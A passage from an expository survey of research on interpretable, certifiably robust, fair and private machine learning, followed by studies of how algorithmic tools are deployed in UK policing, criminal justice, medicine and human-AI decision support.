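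The researchers find such differences by collecting the model's vectors for "contains vegetables" and training a sparse autoencoder on them. This network has to rebuild each vector using only a few features from a long list, which pushes each feature towards standing for something specific. They treat every feature as a possible sub-concept and label each picture by whether the feature is active. People work out what a sub-concept means by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. Finally, the researchers train a new model with the sub-concepts built in beneath the broad concept, so that a person can correct either level.

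Hill and colleagues found that people could understand the discovered sub-concepts and that correcting them improved accuracy. Their tests included a user study and a new set of computer-generated kitchen scenes. *Digging Deeper* (2026) extends the method from two levels to several, so that a sub-concept can have its own sub-concepts.

Sparse autoencoders are also a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Researchers in that field usually take a network trained for another purpose and try to work out which internal features it uses and how it combines them to produce an output. Shapley credits and counterfactuals don't require examining the network's internals, since a program can calculate them by changing the inputs and watching the outputs. In concept-based models, designers impose the internal structure instead of discovering it.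 The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) makes this distinction between concepts that researchers find in a network's neurons after training and bottlenecks in which each concept has its own neuron from the start.

In a small comparison of the two approaches, Koh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the bird concepts from the internal activity of a standard network. The classifiers got 9% of the concepts wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck models. A network not trained on a concept may not represent it clearly, and even if a classifier can read the concept, the network may not use it. Building the concepts in makes them easier to read and correct, but a bottleneck model covers only the concepts that somebody listed. This limitation matters little for knee x-rays, where radiologists already grade arthritis by an agreed set of signs, but more for a system whose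 developers don't know what to look for.

Hill and colleagues combine the approaches, but they search inside a concept-based model, which people have already organised around broad labels. Researchers have much less to start from in a network without those labels.

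## Robustness and guarantees that can be checked

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested their models on photographs of birds with added noise. Those tests couldn't rule out that another change, just as slight, would ruin the results. Researchers have known since 2013 that altering an image too little for a person to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Weller's group has therefore worked on certificates, which are mathematical guarantees that a property holds for every input in a stated set.

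### What robustness means

A classifier $f$ is robust at a point $x$ if every input within a small distance $r$ of $x$ gets the same answer:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x' - x \rVert \le r.$$

Here $x$ might be a chest x-ray and $r$ the most that any pixel may change. This covers one patient. Robustness over a distribution concerns a whole population, and asks how bad the average error could get if the population itself changed somewhat, for example because a hospital in another region started using the model. If $P$ is the original population and $Q$ any population within distance $\gamma$ of it, the quantity to bound is

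$$\max_{Q:\; W(P,Q)\le\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\text{error}(x)\big],$$

where $W$ measures how far apart two populations are.

A model can be robust at a point and still be wrong there. A model that diagnoses pneumonia in everybody is perfectly robust, because no change to the x-ray alters its answer, but it is wrong about every healthy patient. A robust model can also be trained to predict the wrong thing. A bail model trained on arrest records could predict arrests accurately and give the same answer under every small change to its input, even though the court wanted to know about offences.

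### Passing a bound through a network

Nobody can certify a model by trying every input. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and if each pixel could only go up or down by one fixed step, there would already be about $10^{236}$ versions to try. Methods that find the exact worst case without trying every input are also extremely slow for large networks. Interval bound propagation takes little compute, but it gives a safe overestimate of the worst case rather than the exact value.

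A neural network consists of layers of simple units. A typical unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. Take a unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; 2a - b + 0.5)$$

with $a$ somewhere between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is smallest when $a$ is small and $b$ is large, which gives $1.8 - 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.7$. It is largest in the opposite case, $2.2 - 0.4 + 0.5 = 2.3$. So the output lies between 1.7 and 2.3, whatever the exact inputs, and this range becomes an input to the next layer.

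Software does this for a whole layer at once by tracking the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $c$, the new values before the cut-off at zero are

$$\mu' = W\mu + c, \qquad r' = |W|\, r.$$

In the example, the centre is $2 - 0.5 + 0.5 = 2$ and the half-width is $2(0.1) + 1(0.1) = 0.3$, which gives the same range. After the last layer, each category's score has a range. If the lowest possible score for "pneumonia" is above the highest possible score for "healthy", no allowed change can alter the diagnosis. The whole calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

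The program overestimates because it treats the ranges as unrelated. Suppose a neighbouring unit computes $\max(0, 2a)$, which lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the next layer subtracts it from the first unit. The $2a$ cancels, so the true difference is $0.5 - b$, between −0.1 and 0.1. But the program uses only the two ranges, so it gets $1.7 - 2.2 = -0.5$ to $2.3 - 1.8 = 0.5$, which is five times too wide. The excess tends to grow with every layer. A certificate obtained this way is still valid, but failing to get one doesn't show that the model is fragile.

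Researchers partly address this by training for certification. They add the width of the final range to the loss, so training favours networks with tight bounds. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Explanations that stay stable

The same technique works for properties other than the prediction. Heat maps usually rest on the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes as each input feature changes. Small edits to a picture can move the highlighted region almost anywhere. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, bounded how far an explanation can move. For each feature $i$, they defined its fragility over a set $T$ of allowed inputs as

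$$\delta_i = \max_{x \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i} - \min_{x \in T} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_i}.$$

A program computes a gradient by running the network forwards and then working backwards through the layers, so the method passes ranges of values through both stages. The backward stage multiplies one uncertain quantity by another. If one lies between 1 and 2 and the other between −1 and 3, the program calculates the four products of their end points and takes the smallest and largest, −2 and 6, as the bounds of the result. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs. The method can also let the model's parameters vary, which covers cases where somebody tampers with a model to change its explanations.

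They tested this on six datasets, with the following losses of accuracy from training for stable explanations.

| Data | Network | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Income records; credit records | Two layers of 256 units | None |
| Handwritten digits | Small networks of two types | 2% per 0.01 of allowed pixel change |
| Chest x-rays | Small image network | 3% |
| Skin conditions | Small image network | 5% |
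| Blood cells | Small image network | 20% |

Only their training method produced certificates on all six. The share of blood cell pictures with a certified explanation rose from 0% to 73%, but accuracy fell further than any laboratory would accept.

Part of the stability comes from simplifying the model. Wicker and colleagues note that their training makes a network behave more linearly around each input, and a linear model weighs each feature the same way everywhere, so its explanation changes little. This is fine if the simpler model is accurate enough. But a stable explanation can still be unhelpful, and the certificate doesn't cover whether a person would learn anything from it.

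The test on financial records checked whether someone could slightly edit an application and thereby push gender into the five features that the explanation ranks highest. This guards against explanations that make a fair model look biased. A biased model whose explanation makes it look fair is more worrying, and the guarantee there is weak because it covers only changes of up to 2.5% in each parameter. A firm that wanted to hide a bias could change its model by more than that. In a separate experiment, the researchers deliberately biased the training labels. As the bias grew, gender gained weight in the gradients of their networks, much more clearly than in those of other networks. This is encouraging, but it is an ordinary test with no guarantee, and the researchers warn against using it in place of a fairness evaluation.

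The medical images were 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than a hospital scan. The largest networks had just over half a million parameters. For VGG16, a much larger image network, the ranges became too wide to be useful.

### Similar people, similar treatment

Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar people similarly. In symbols, for a person $x$ and anyone $x'$ who counts as similar,

$$d(x, x') \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon.$$

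The distance $d$ has to ignore the sensitive attribute and anything correlated with it. In *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, Wicker, Piratla and Weller (2023) predicted gender, the sensitive attribute, from the other features, and gave little weight to differences along the combinations of features that predicted it well. A man in a typically male occupation and a woman in a typically female one might therefore count as nearly identical applicants.

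The people similar to $x$ form a tilted oval region in the space of features. The researchers put a box around this region and passed the box through the network. If the output range is no wider than $\epsilon$, the model is certified as fair to $x$. This again takes about two runs of the network.

A fairness guarantee for one applicant doesn't cover other applicants. Earlier researchers had tried to certify fairness for every conceivable input, including, in the paper's example, a three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. Training a network with just 32 hidden units to meet this standard could take 12 hours on a machine with several graphics processors.

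Wicker, Piratla and Weller instead bounded the average unfairness over all populations close to the observed one. They measured the distance between two populations by how far people's features would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. In the simplest version, with 1,000 people and $\gamma = 0.1$, the worst case could shift everybody by 0.1, or shift 100 people by 1 and the other 900 not at all. A program searches for the most damaging shifts within this limit. To keep the bound safe, it widens the box of feature values around each person instead of assuming a direction of movement.

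The main tests used US census data. Networks with two layers of 256 units predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had a job, or had health insurance. Each pair of figures gives accuracy and the certified bound on unfairness.

| Training | Income | Job | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out gender | 82.0%, 1.000 | 80.9%, 0.999 | 72.1%, 1.000 |
| Certify for each person in the data | 77.1%, 0.130 | 74.3%, 0.178 | 69.9%, 0.288 |
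| Certify across nearby populations | 72.5%, 0.042 | 72.4%, 0.067 | 68.1%, 0.071 |

The outputs run from 0 to 1, so a bound of 1 guarantees nothing. Leaving out gender, which is all that treatment parity requires, therefore produced no useful certificate. The strictest training produced a strong certificate but reduced accuracy by up to 9.5 percentage points. A model can easily achieve low unfairness by giving everybody nearly the same answer, so the bound and the accuracy have to be read together.

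Training for individual fairness can also worsen some measures of fairness between groups. On the income data, the strictest training reduced the gap in favourable predictions between men and women from 0.074 to zero, but raised a measure of the gap in error rates from 0.027 to 0.094. Across all the datasets and measures, group fairness improved more often than it got worse.

The researchers then trained models on Californians and applied them to other states, choosing $\gamma$ from the measured distances between states. They also computed a lower bound by searching for a damaging shift. This bound closely tracked the worst unfairness they saw in any state, while the certified upper bound was higher, though not unreasonably so. The gap between the bounds depends heavily on $\gamma$. In a network with two layers of 16 units, raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.2 widened the gap to almost a factor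 of ten. Larger networks also got worse bounds without necessarily being less fair.

Sampling error is a further problem. By the formula in the paper, a sample of $n$ people pins down the true average to within $\tau$, with probability $1 - \lambda$, if

$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\ln\frac{2}{\lambda}.$$

With 1,000 people and 95% confidence, $\tau$ is about 0.043, as large as the best bound in the table. The formula is conservative, but a regulator would need far more people to rely on a bound of 0.042.

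The method's main advantage is speed. On a laptop, its slower form of training took less than an hour for a network of 4,096 units, and a faster form took under five minutes for networks of similar size. The older method took up to ten hours for 64 units.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Computing any of these bounds requires the model's parameters, which a bank may refuse to give an auditor. *Blind Justice* dealt with the same conflict by having a company and a regulator compute together. Weller later co-wrote work that uses zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

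In a standard illustration of a zero-knowledge proof, a colour-blind sceptic holds a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical. The sceptic either swaps them behind their back or doesn't, then shows them to a friend and asks whether they were swapped. If the friend is right twenty times in a row, the sceptic is convinced that the colours differ, because somebody who couldn't see the colours would have about a one in a million chance of doing that. The sceptic still doesn't know which ball is red. Proofs about models use far more elaborate mathematics but have the same features. An honest prover can always convince the verifier, a cheat almost never can, and the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

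Shamsabadi, Wyllie and colleagues used this in *Confidential-PROFITT* (2023) to let a company prove that it had trained a decision tree fairly. The usual alternative is to audit the finished tree, but they point out that the verdict may depend heavily on which test cases the auditor picks.

The company first commits to its training data and its tree, which is the cryptographic equivalent of putting them in a sealed envelope. It then proves that the tree came from a fair training procedure. The procedure limits how much each yes-or-no question in the tree may reveal about the sensitive attribute, measured as information gain. Suppose 50 men and 50 women reach a question. If it sends 25 of each down either branch, a person's branch reveals nothing about their sex, and the gain is 0. If it sends 45 men and 5 women one way and the others the other way, the gain is

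$$1 - \big(-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1\big) \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 1, and a strict limit would forbid the question. Small gains can add up, though. With a limit of 0.05 bits, a tree six questions deep could still reveal up to 0.3 bits in total.

On four datasets, including COMPAS records and credit defaults, a company could certify its decision tree to an auditor in under two minutes, both for impact parity and for a rule that equalises error rates between groups. The method extends to models that combine many trees.

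Unlike the security proof for *Blind Justice*, this one doesn't assume that the company follows the protocol. But the company has to hold the sensitive attributes, which customers in *Blind Justice* never revealed to it. The proof also covers only the data the company sealed in the envelope, so it would still succeed if the company had made up the records.

Other groups have since extended the idea. In *FairProof*, Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) applied it to the fairness of neural networks. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the first such proof of correct training for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees and that companies often use on tabular data. *AudiFair* reports that proving a fairness audit of 100 such trees took 42 seconds and checking the proof took two. Some certificates, including those in *Blind Justice*, cover only a fixed set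 of people. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* proposes to certify fairness on the cases that arrive while the system is in use.

### Checking that refusals are honest

Many systems decline to answer when they are unsure and pass the case to a person. This is normally good practice, but a dishonest lender could abuse it by making its model report low confidence for applicants it didn't want. Those applicants would end up in a slow review, and no refusal would appear in the statistics. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) designed a check for this in *Confidential Guardian*.

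The check relies on calibration. A model is calibrated if, among the cases where it reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. If a model reports 60% confidence for 100 applicants but is right for 95 of them, the uncertainty it reports for that group is not genuine, or at least not justified.

1. The lender commits to its model. The auditor supplies a reference set of cases with known answers.
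2. The lender proves, for each case, that the committed model produced the stated prediction and confidence.
3. The proof sorts the cases into bins by confidence, without showing the auditor which case went where.
4. For each bin $B_m$, the lender proves that accuracy and average confidence differ by no more than a public limit $\alpha$:

$$\big|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\big| \le \alpha.$$

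The auditor learns only whether the model passed. Proofs like those in step 2 can show that the confidence given to a real applicant also came from the committed model.

To test the check, the researchers built models with artificially low confidence for a chosen group. On a set of loans, the tampering changed accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.8%, so an auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed it. The average calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029, which is also easy to overlook. But the error in the affected bin was 0.11, which is why the check treats each bin separately.

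For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case on a laptop. A model of people's incomes needed 0.73 seconds and 4.8 megabytes, so 1,000 cases would take about 12 minutes. For a network that estimates age from faces, Rabanser and colleagues put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per picture, so 1,000 pictures would take nearly four days.

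The reference set must include enough people from the affected group. When the researchers removed them, the tampering became much harder to detect. A model can also fail the check through carelessness, so a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove bad intent. If a lender has collected little data on some group, its model's uncertainty about them may be genuine, and the model will pass the check even though those people end up in the slow queue.

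### Private answers

A trained model can reveal details of the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this. A method $M$ has the property if, for any two datasets $A$ and $B$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$P\big(M(A) \in S\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\, P\big(M(B) \in S\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, including one person's record can make an output at most about 11% more likely. Developers usually get this guarantee by adding noise during training. In private prediction, they leave the model unchanged and add noise to its answers. They normally choose the amount of noise by assuming that one person's data could flip any answer. This is rarely true, and the excess noise makes the answers less accurate.

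In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) aim to add only as much noise as each answer requires. During training, they track a range for every parameter, wide enough to contain any value it could have reached if up to $k$ people had joined or left the data. They then run a new case through the network with these ranges. If the answer is the same across the ranges, adding or removing up to $k$ people can't change it. If $k^*$ is the smallest number for which this certificate fails, the noise can shrink in proportion to $e^{-2\beta k^*}$, where $\beta$ depends on the privacy target. For $\epsilon = 1$ and a typical setting of the other privacy parameter, $k^* = 50$ gives 0.017, compared with 1 in the worst case. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the definition above because it allows a very small additional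 probability.

They tested the method on retinal scans, adding 7,754 scans of a condition absent from the original model's training data. For small $k$, they certified well over 90% of the test predictions, and accuracy stayed high at values of $\epsilon$ up to ten times smaller than with worst-case noise. They also classified film reviews as positive or negative, with accuracy near 80%. GPT-2 turned each review into a list of 768 numbers, which a network of 100 units then classified. Only this small network was certified, although the paper describes the experiment as a test on a large language model. The researchers assumed that GPT-2's own training data raised no privacy concern.

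One certified training run takes two to four times as long as a normal one, and the best results need several runs with different values of $k$. Private prediction has usually given a worse balance of privacy and accuracy than private training. A follow-up, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), describes the tighter bounds as a significant step towards closing that gap, which implies the gap remains.

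A company can also claim to have trained a model privately when it hasn't. An audit after training can't confirm the claim, because it gives only a lower bound on how much the model leaks. *Confidential-DPproof*, by Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, instead produces a zero-knowledge proof during training that the company properly added the noise needed for privacy. The proof took about 100 hours for an image classifier with 91% accuracy, compared with two minutes for a fair decision tree.

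### Deleting data so that it stays deleted

If somebody withdraws their data, the sure way to remove its influence is to retrain the model without it. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed "unlearning" methods that adjust the existing model. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) asked whether these methods remove the influence or only hide it. The methods are also used to remove dangerous knowledge from language models, but the researchers chose small image classifiers because they could retrain these from scratch and use the results as a standard for real forgetting.

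In one test, the data to forget were unusual pictures of aeroplanes. A network trained without them classified about 50% correctly, and many unlearning methods reduced the original network's accuracy on them to about the same level. The researchers then trained all the networks a little further on only the remaining pictures. The network first trained without the unusual pictures stayed at 50% on them, but many of the unlearned networks returned to nearly 100%. The usual test of unlearning did not detect that the forgotten pictures still influenced these networks.

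The choice of unusual pictures matters because a network can classify a typical picture of an aeroplane correctly without having been trained on it, so forgetting that picture changes very little.

Methods that moved the parameters further from their original values resisted recovery better. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore designed new methods that deliberately increase this distance, and these resisted recovery better than any existing method they tried, including one developed to withstand tampering. This is experimental evidence rather than a certificate, so a different recovery attempt might still succeed. The finding may also not carry over to language models in this simple form. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that total distance can mislead for language models, because a large change may fall on parameters that matter for what the model should keep. It proposes measuring whether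 the change falls on the parameters that held the unwanted material.

### What a certificate leaves out

Every guarantee here is about a formula that someone chose. Wicker, Piratla and Weller had to decide which people count as similar and how far a population may drift. If the distance measure were poorly chosen, the certificate would be valid but would cover the wrong property. They also say that individual fairness is only one aspect of fairness and doesn't amount to a full evaluation.

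The bigger omission is harm that nobody has written down as a formula. A bail tool could be certified for everything in this section: stable predictions, stable explanations, similar treatment of similar defendants, and private data. Judges might still stop listening to defendants because the score is quicker, or a court might detain more people because risk assessments have become cheap. Neither harm is a property of the model, so no calculation on its parameters would reveal it.

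A partial guarantee still reduces how much people have to take on trust. Without *Confidential-PROFITT*, an auditor who can't see the model has to take the company's word that its data are real, that it chose a sensible definition of fairness, that it trained the tree as it claims, and that it uses the same tree for customers. The proof removes the need to trust the claim about training, and proofs of individual predictions, like those in *Confidential Guardian*, could do the same for the claim about which tree customers face. An inspector can check the rest by ordinary means, such as comparing a sample of the records with real customers. Weller has also co-written proposals for making AI developers' claims checkable, and an account of a 2025 pilot of certification in finance.

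This reply is convincing as long as people know what the guarantee covers. If a bank advertised its lending model as "mathematically certified fair", the claim would be true in the sense that the model satisfied a formula, but most customers would take it to mean something much broader.

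## Safe deployment in policing, medicine and finance

Whether a system is safe to deploy depends on both the system and its setting, including the people who use it. Suppose two hospitals use the same model, which misreads 10 of every 100 scans. A radiologist at one hospital catches eight of the mistakes, leaving two patients with a wrong result, while a rushed radiologist at the other catches only two, leaving eight. Any certificate for the model would be equally valid at both hospitals.

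Cambridge researchers have collected engineers' accounts of what went wrong, tried to find out which tools public bodies use, and run experiments on people who take advice from models. They have produced much less evidence about what happened to patients, defendants and customers once a system was in use.

### Where deployments go wrong

*Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2020) surveys published accounts of single projects, reviews of particular industries, and papers in which engineers looked back on their experience. Nearly all of these sources dated from the previous five years. The survey sorts the problems it finds by the stage of work at which they arise.

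| Stage | What the team does | Some of the problems |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Finds, cleans and labels data | Data scattered across many systems; too few experts to label them |
| Model learning | Chooses and trains a model | Cost of computing; models that nobody can interpret |
| Model verification | Checks the model against requirements | Choosing the right measure of success; testing rare cases |
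| Model deployment | Connects the model to other software, then monitors and updates it | Feedback loops; a world that changes after training |

Ethics, law, security and users' trust come up at every stage.

Many deployment problems start with the data, before there is a model. The developers of Firebird, a system for choosing which buildings Atlanta's fire department should inspect, had to combine 12 datasets, including past fires and business licences, which recorded addresses in different formats and with different spellings. At Twitter, many separate services each handled one operation, so data scientists struggled to find out which service stored which data about a user. Wrong labels can be worse than missing ones, and in research on internet traffic, some automatic labelling tools got almost every label wrong for certain applications.

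Some systems learn by trial and error. In a laboratory they can try anything, but engineers can't allow that on a real machine, so the data contain few dangerous situations and the system doesn't learn to recognise them. Developers of self-driving cars train their systems in simulators instead, but if a simulator models friction slightly wrong, the trained system can fail on a real road.

The survey supports its main conclusion, that practitioners run into problems at every stage, but it can't show which problems are the most common or do the most damage. Paleyes and his co-authors conducted no interviews and chose not to rank the problems, and a company has little reason to publish an account of a system that hurt its customers.

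Lawrence's Turing AI Fellowship, "Innovation to Deployment: Machine Learning Systems Design", deals with systems made of many models. If one model's output is another's input, retraining the first can disrupt the second even though the second has not been changed. The aim is to make such systems easier to understand, monitor and repair as a whole.

### Algorithms in UK criminal justice

In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) tried to find out which algorithms the police, courts and prisons were using, mainly in England and Wales. They knew of no complete list, so they compiled a partial one from government websites, reports, journal and news articles, freedom of information requests and conversations with police officers. They left out facial recognition and several other surveillance technologies.

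They found algorithmic tools at almost every decision point. The main exception was the Crown Prosecution Service, which did not use algorithms to help decide whether to charge people.

| Tool | User | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iHotSpot | Metropolitan Police | Predicts where crime will happen each day |
| Evidence-Based Investigative Tool | Kent Police | Uses eight questions to advise whether a minor assault is worth investigating |
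| Gangs violence matrix | Metropolitan Police | Grades suspected gang members red, amber or green, both as threats and as possible victims |
| Harm Assessment Risk Tool | Durham Constabulary | Picks out medium-risk suspects, who can avoid prosecution by completing a four-month programme |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | Probation service | Predicts proven reoffending within one and two years |
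| Digital categorisation service | Prisons | Suggests a security category for each prisoner |

Information about what a tool was for was much easier to find than evidence of whether it worked. Avon and Somerset Police, for example, reported that officers were satisfied with its tools, but Zilka and colleagues could not tell whether the force measured any improvement in decisions. Kent Police and the Metropolitan Police had used and then abandoned PredPol, an American program for predicting where crime will happen. A force could introduce a new tool without a trial, and forces that did run trials seldom published the results. The Home Office denied that police were using technology without proper evaluation, but it was unclear what the evaluations consisted of or who was responsible for them.

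Public bodies often say that their algorithms only advise and that a person makes the decision, which is a safeguard only if the person can check the advice. Prison staff can change the security category the computer suggests, but the suggestion depends partly on intelligence reports that are hard for staff to verify and for prisoners to challenge. Critics feared that biased intelligence about Muslim and ethnic minority men could affect them throughout their sentence. Prison policy makes a local manager responsible for ensuring that the decisions are fair. Zilka and colleagues doubt that local managers are equipped to do this, which seems reasonable, since even specialists struggle to test a model for bias without the right data.

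Several police forces take their plans to ethics committees, often made up of volunteers. A committee may see a project only after the force has spent a lot of money and time on it, which makes it awkward to say no. Zilka and colleagues wanted forces to document a tool's goal, why it should meet that goal better than the alternatives, and how they would monitor it in use.

The Metropolitan Police dropped its gangs violence matrix in February 2024, and Durham police have given up their risk tool. But predictive policing continues, and Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of UK forces had used some form of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the limits on fully automated decisions. In January 2026 the government announced plans for a national centre for AI in policing and a large expansion of live facial recognition.

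General-purpose chatbots have also brought a risk that the 2022 survey didn't cover. When West Midlands Police advised keeping an Israeli club's supporters away from a football match in Birmingham, its evidence included an earlier match that never took place. In January 2026 the chief constable told Parliament that the error came from Microsoft Copilot. Nobody had bought Copilot as a crime prediction tool, so a register of such tools would not have listed it.

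### How unequal enforcement gets into risk scores

A tool used early in the criminal justice process can distort the results of one used later. If an algorithm sends more patrols to one neighbourhood, police arrest its residents more often, and a risk tool that counts arrests will then rate them as more dangerous. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much unequal arrest rates affect risk scores.

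If the police make an arrest for 20% of the offences that one group commits and 10% of those that another commits, two arrests represent an average of 10 offences in the first group and 20 in the second. A tool that gives the same score to people with equal arrest records will therefore tend to score people in the first group higher than people in the second who have committed the same number of offences. Comparing people with equal arrest records does not reveal this bias.

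The researchers took 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012. They calculated each person's score on four tools whose formulas are public. For each group and type of crime, they then estimated the number of offences that had led to no arrest:

$$U = \lambda\,\frac{A}{r} - A$$

Here $A$ is the number of arrests, $r$ is the share of offences that lead to arrest, and $\lambda$ is the share of all offences committed by people with an arrest record. The values of $r$ came from two national surveys, one in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving and one in which victims report crimes against them. A program then assigned the unrecorded offences at random to the people in each group, giving more to those with more arrests.

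The table shows how much higher Black people scored than white people of similar age and the same sex, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Tool | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale, version 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

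None of the four tools uses race as an input. An auditor with only arrest records would have found small gaps and might well have passed all four.

The size of the gaps is uncertain because the unrecorded offences are simulated. The figures in the table assume that people with an arrest record committed every offence ($\lambda = 1$), which can't be true. But the gap between Black and white people persisted when Zilka and colleagues tried values down to 0.3 and different ways of distributing the offences. They also applied national arrest rates to a single county. When they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the gaps roughly doubled. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the survey of victims had too little data on them for this result to be reliable.

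The Offender Group Reconviction Scale is a British tool, but the test applied its formula to Texan records. A similar study of England and Wales would need British arrest rates.

A biased score also doesn't necessarily lead to a biased decision. Zilka and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac on judges in Virginia who started using a risk tool. Incarceration and crime rates didn't change as a result, and there was no evidence that racial disparities in sentencing changed. It isn't known how much attention the judges paid to the scores. Studies of outcomes after deployment are rare, and this one suggests that the effect of a risk tool depends at least as much on the judges as on the formula.

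### Showing people a set of answers

A doctor might do better with a short list of possible diagnoses than with the single answer most systems give, particularly when the model's confidence is low. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller tested this idea in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022) using conformal prediction, which produces lists that contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

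The technique uses a set of cases with known answers. For each one, a program records the score $\tau$ that the model gave to the correct label, and it then finds the threshold $\tau_{\text{cal}}$ that 90% of these scores reach. For a new case $x$, the list contains every label that reaches the threshold:

$$\Gamma(x) = \{\, y : \tau(x, y) \ge \tau_{\text{cal}} \,\}$$

If the threshold is 0.10 and the model scores a photograph as otter 0.50, beaver 0.30, seal 0.12 and mouse 0.08, the list is otter, beaver and seal. The 90% is an average over new cases that resemble the old ones, so lists for difficult photographs may contain the right answer less often.

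In the first experiment, 30 people recruited online each labelled 18 small photographs. Half saw the model's most likely answer and half saw a list of possible answers. In the second, 60 people labelled 15 photographs. Half saw ordinary lists, and the other half saw shorter lists for 12 of the photographs and no advice for the other three, because the model had been trained to leave some cases to the person.

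| Experiment | Advice | Accuracy | Usefulness (1–10) | Trust (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Single answer | 76% | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| First | List | 76% | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Second | List | 67% | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Second | Shorter list, or no advice | 76% | 7.9 | 8.0 |

In the first experiment, people liked the lists and trusted the model more, but were no more accurate. The researchers had given the lists a good chance to help by including six photographs for which the single answer was wrong and the list contained the right one. With 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Even so, a hospital that judged such a system by asking doctors whether they found it useful would get encouraging answers but learn little about the accuracy of their diagnoses.

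The second experiment gives better evidence that withholding advice can help, but Babbar and colleagues chose the photographs to show what the method could do. On the three photographs where the method withheld advice, the ordinary list contained only wrong answers. People who saw those lists picked one of the wrong answers 93% of the time, even though the lists were supposed to convey the model's uncertainty. On the other 12 photographs, shorter lists raised accuracy from 81% to 88%, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

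In a computer simulation without human participants, leaving a fifth of the photographs to a simulated expert cut the average list for the rest from 3.8 labels to 2.4. Removing difficult cases raises the threshold, so fewer wrong labels reach it. The participants in the two experiments, whom the paper calls experts, were members of the public looking at everyday objects and animals, so it is unclear whether doctors would defer less to a bad list.

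### Learning when to show advice

Two people may need help with different cases. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a program called Modiste that learns, for each person, what help to offer and when. The best choice for a case $x$ and a person $h$ is the form of help $A$ with the lowest chance of error:

$$\pi^*(x) = \arg\min_{A}\; r_A(x; h)$$

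Modiste starts with no data about the person, so it has to estimate $r_A$ as they work. Its more successful version looks up similar cases that the person has already answered. If, for example, the person got two out of five wrong alone and one out of five wrong with a model's advice, it shows the advice. It also tries options it has seldom used, in case they are better.

Eighty people took part in the main experiments. Thirty of them each labelled 100 photographs, either alone, with a model's prediction, or with a summary of other people's answers. Modiste's more successful version led to significantly fewer errors by the end than any fixed rule, including one based on what had worked for earlier participants. But the researchers had spoiled some of the images so that each kind of help was good for some animals and bad for others. The experiment shows that Modiste can learn such a pattern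 within 100 decisions, but not how often the pattern occurs in real work.

The other 50 people each answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. People using Modiste did better than people working alone, but on average no better than people who always saw the model's answers. Most participants benefited from the model, although Modiste learned to hide its answers from some of them on mathematics, where the model was weak. The model was an early version of GPT-3.5, and language models have since become so much better at elementary mathematics that this reason for hiding their answers no longer applies.

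Modiste also needs almost immediate feedback on whether each answer was right. A quiz can provide this, but a court may wait months to learn whether a released defendant reoffends, and it never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need extending to handle delayed feedback, but for bail the missing outcomes are a bigger problem than the delay.

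### When an algorithm should withdraw

In *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024), Bhatt and Holli Sargeant, a legal researcher at Cambridge, turned the idea of withholding advice into a proposal for how organisations should govern AI. Under "algorithmic resignation", an organisation decides in advance when people should work without the AI system and builds that rule into the software.

- **The system's performance.** The software withholds a prediction when the model is very uncertain or the case is unlike its training data.
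- **The user's expertise.** A junior doctor might see a prediction that a senior doctor doesn't need, though an overconfident senior doctor might benefit from seeing it too.
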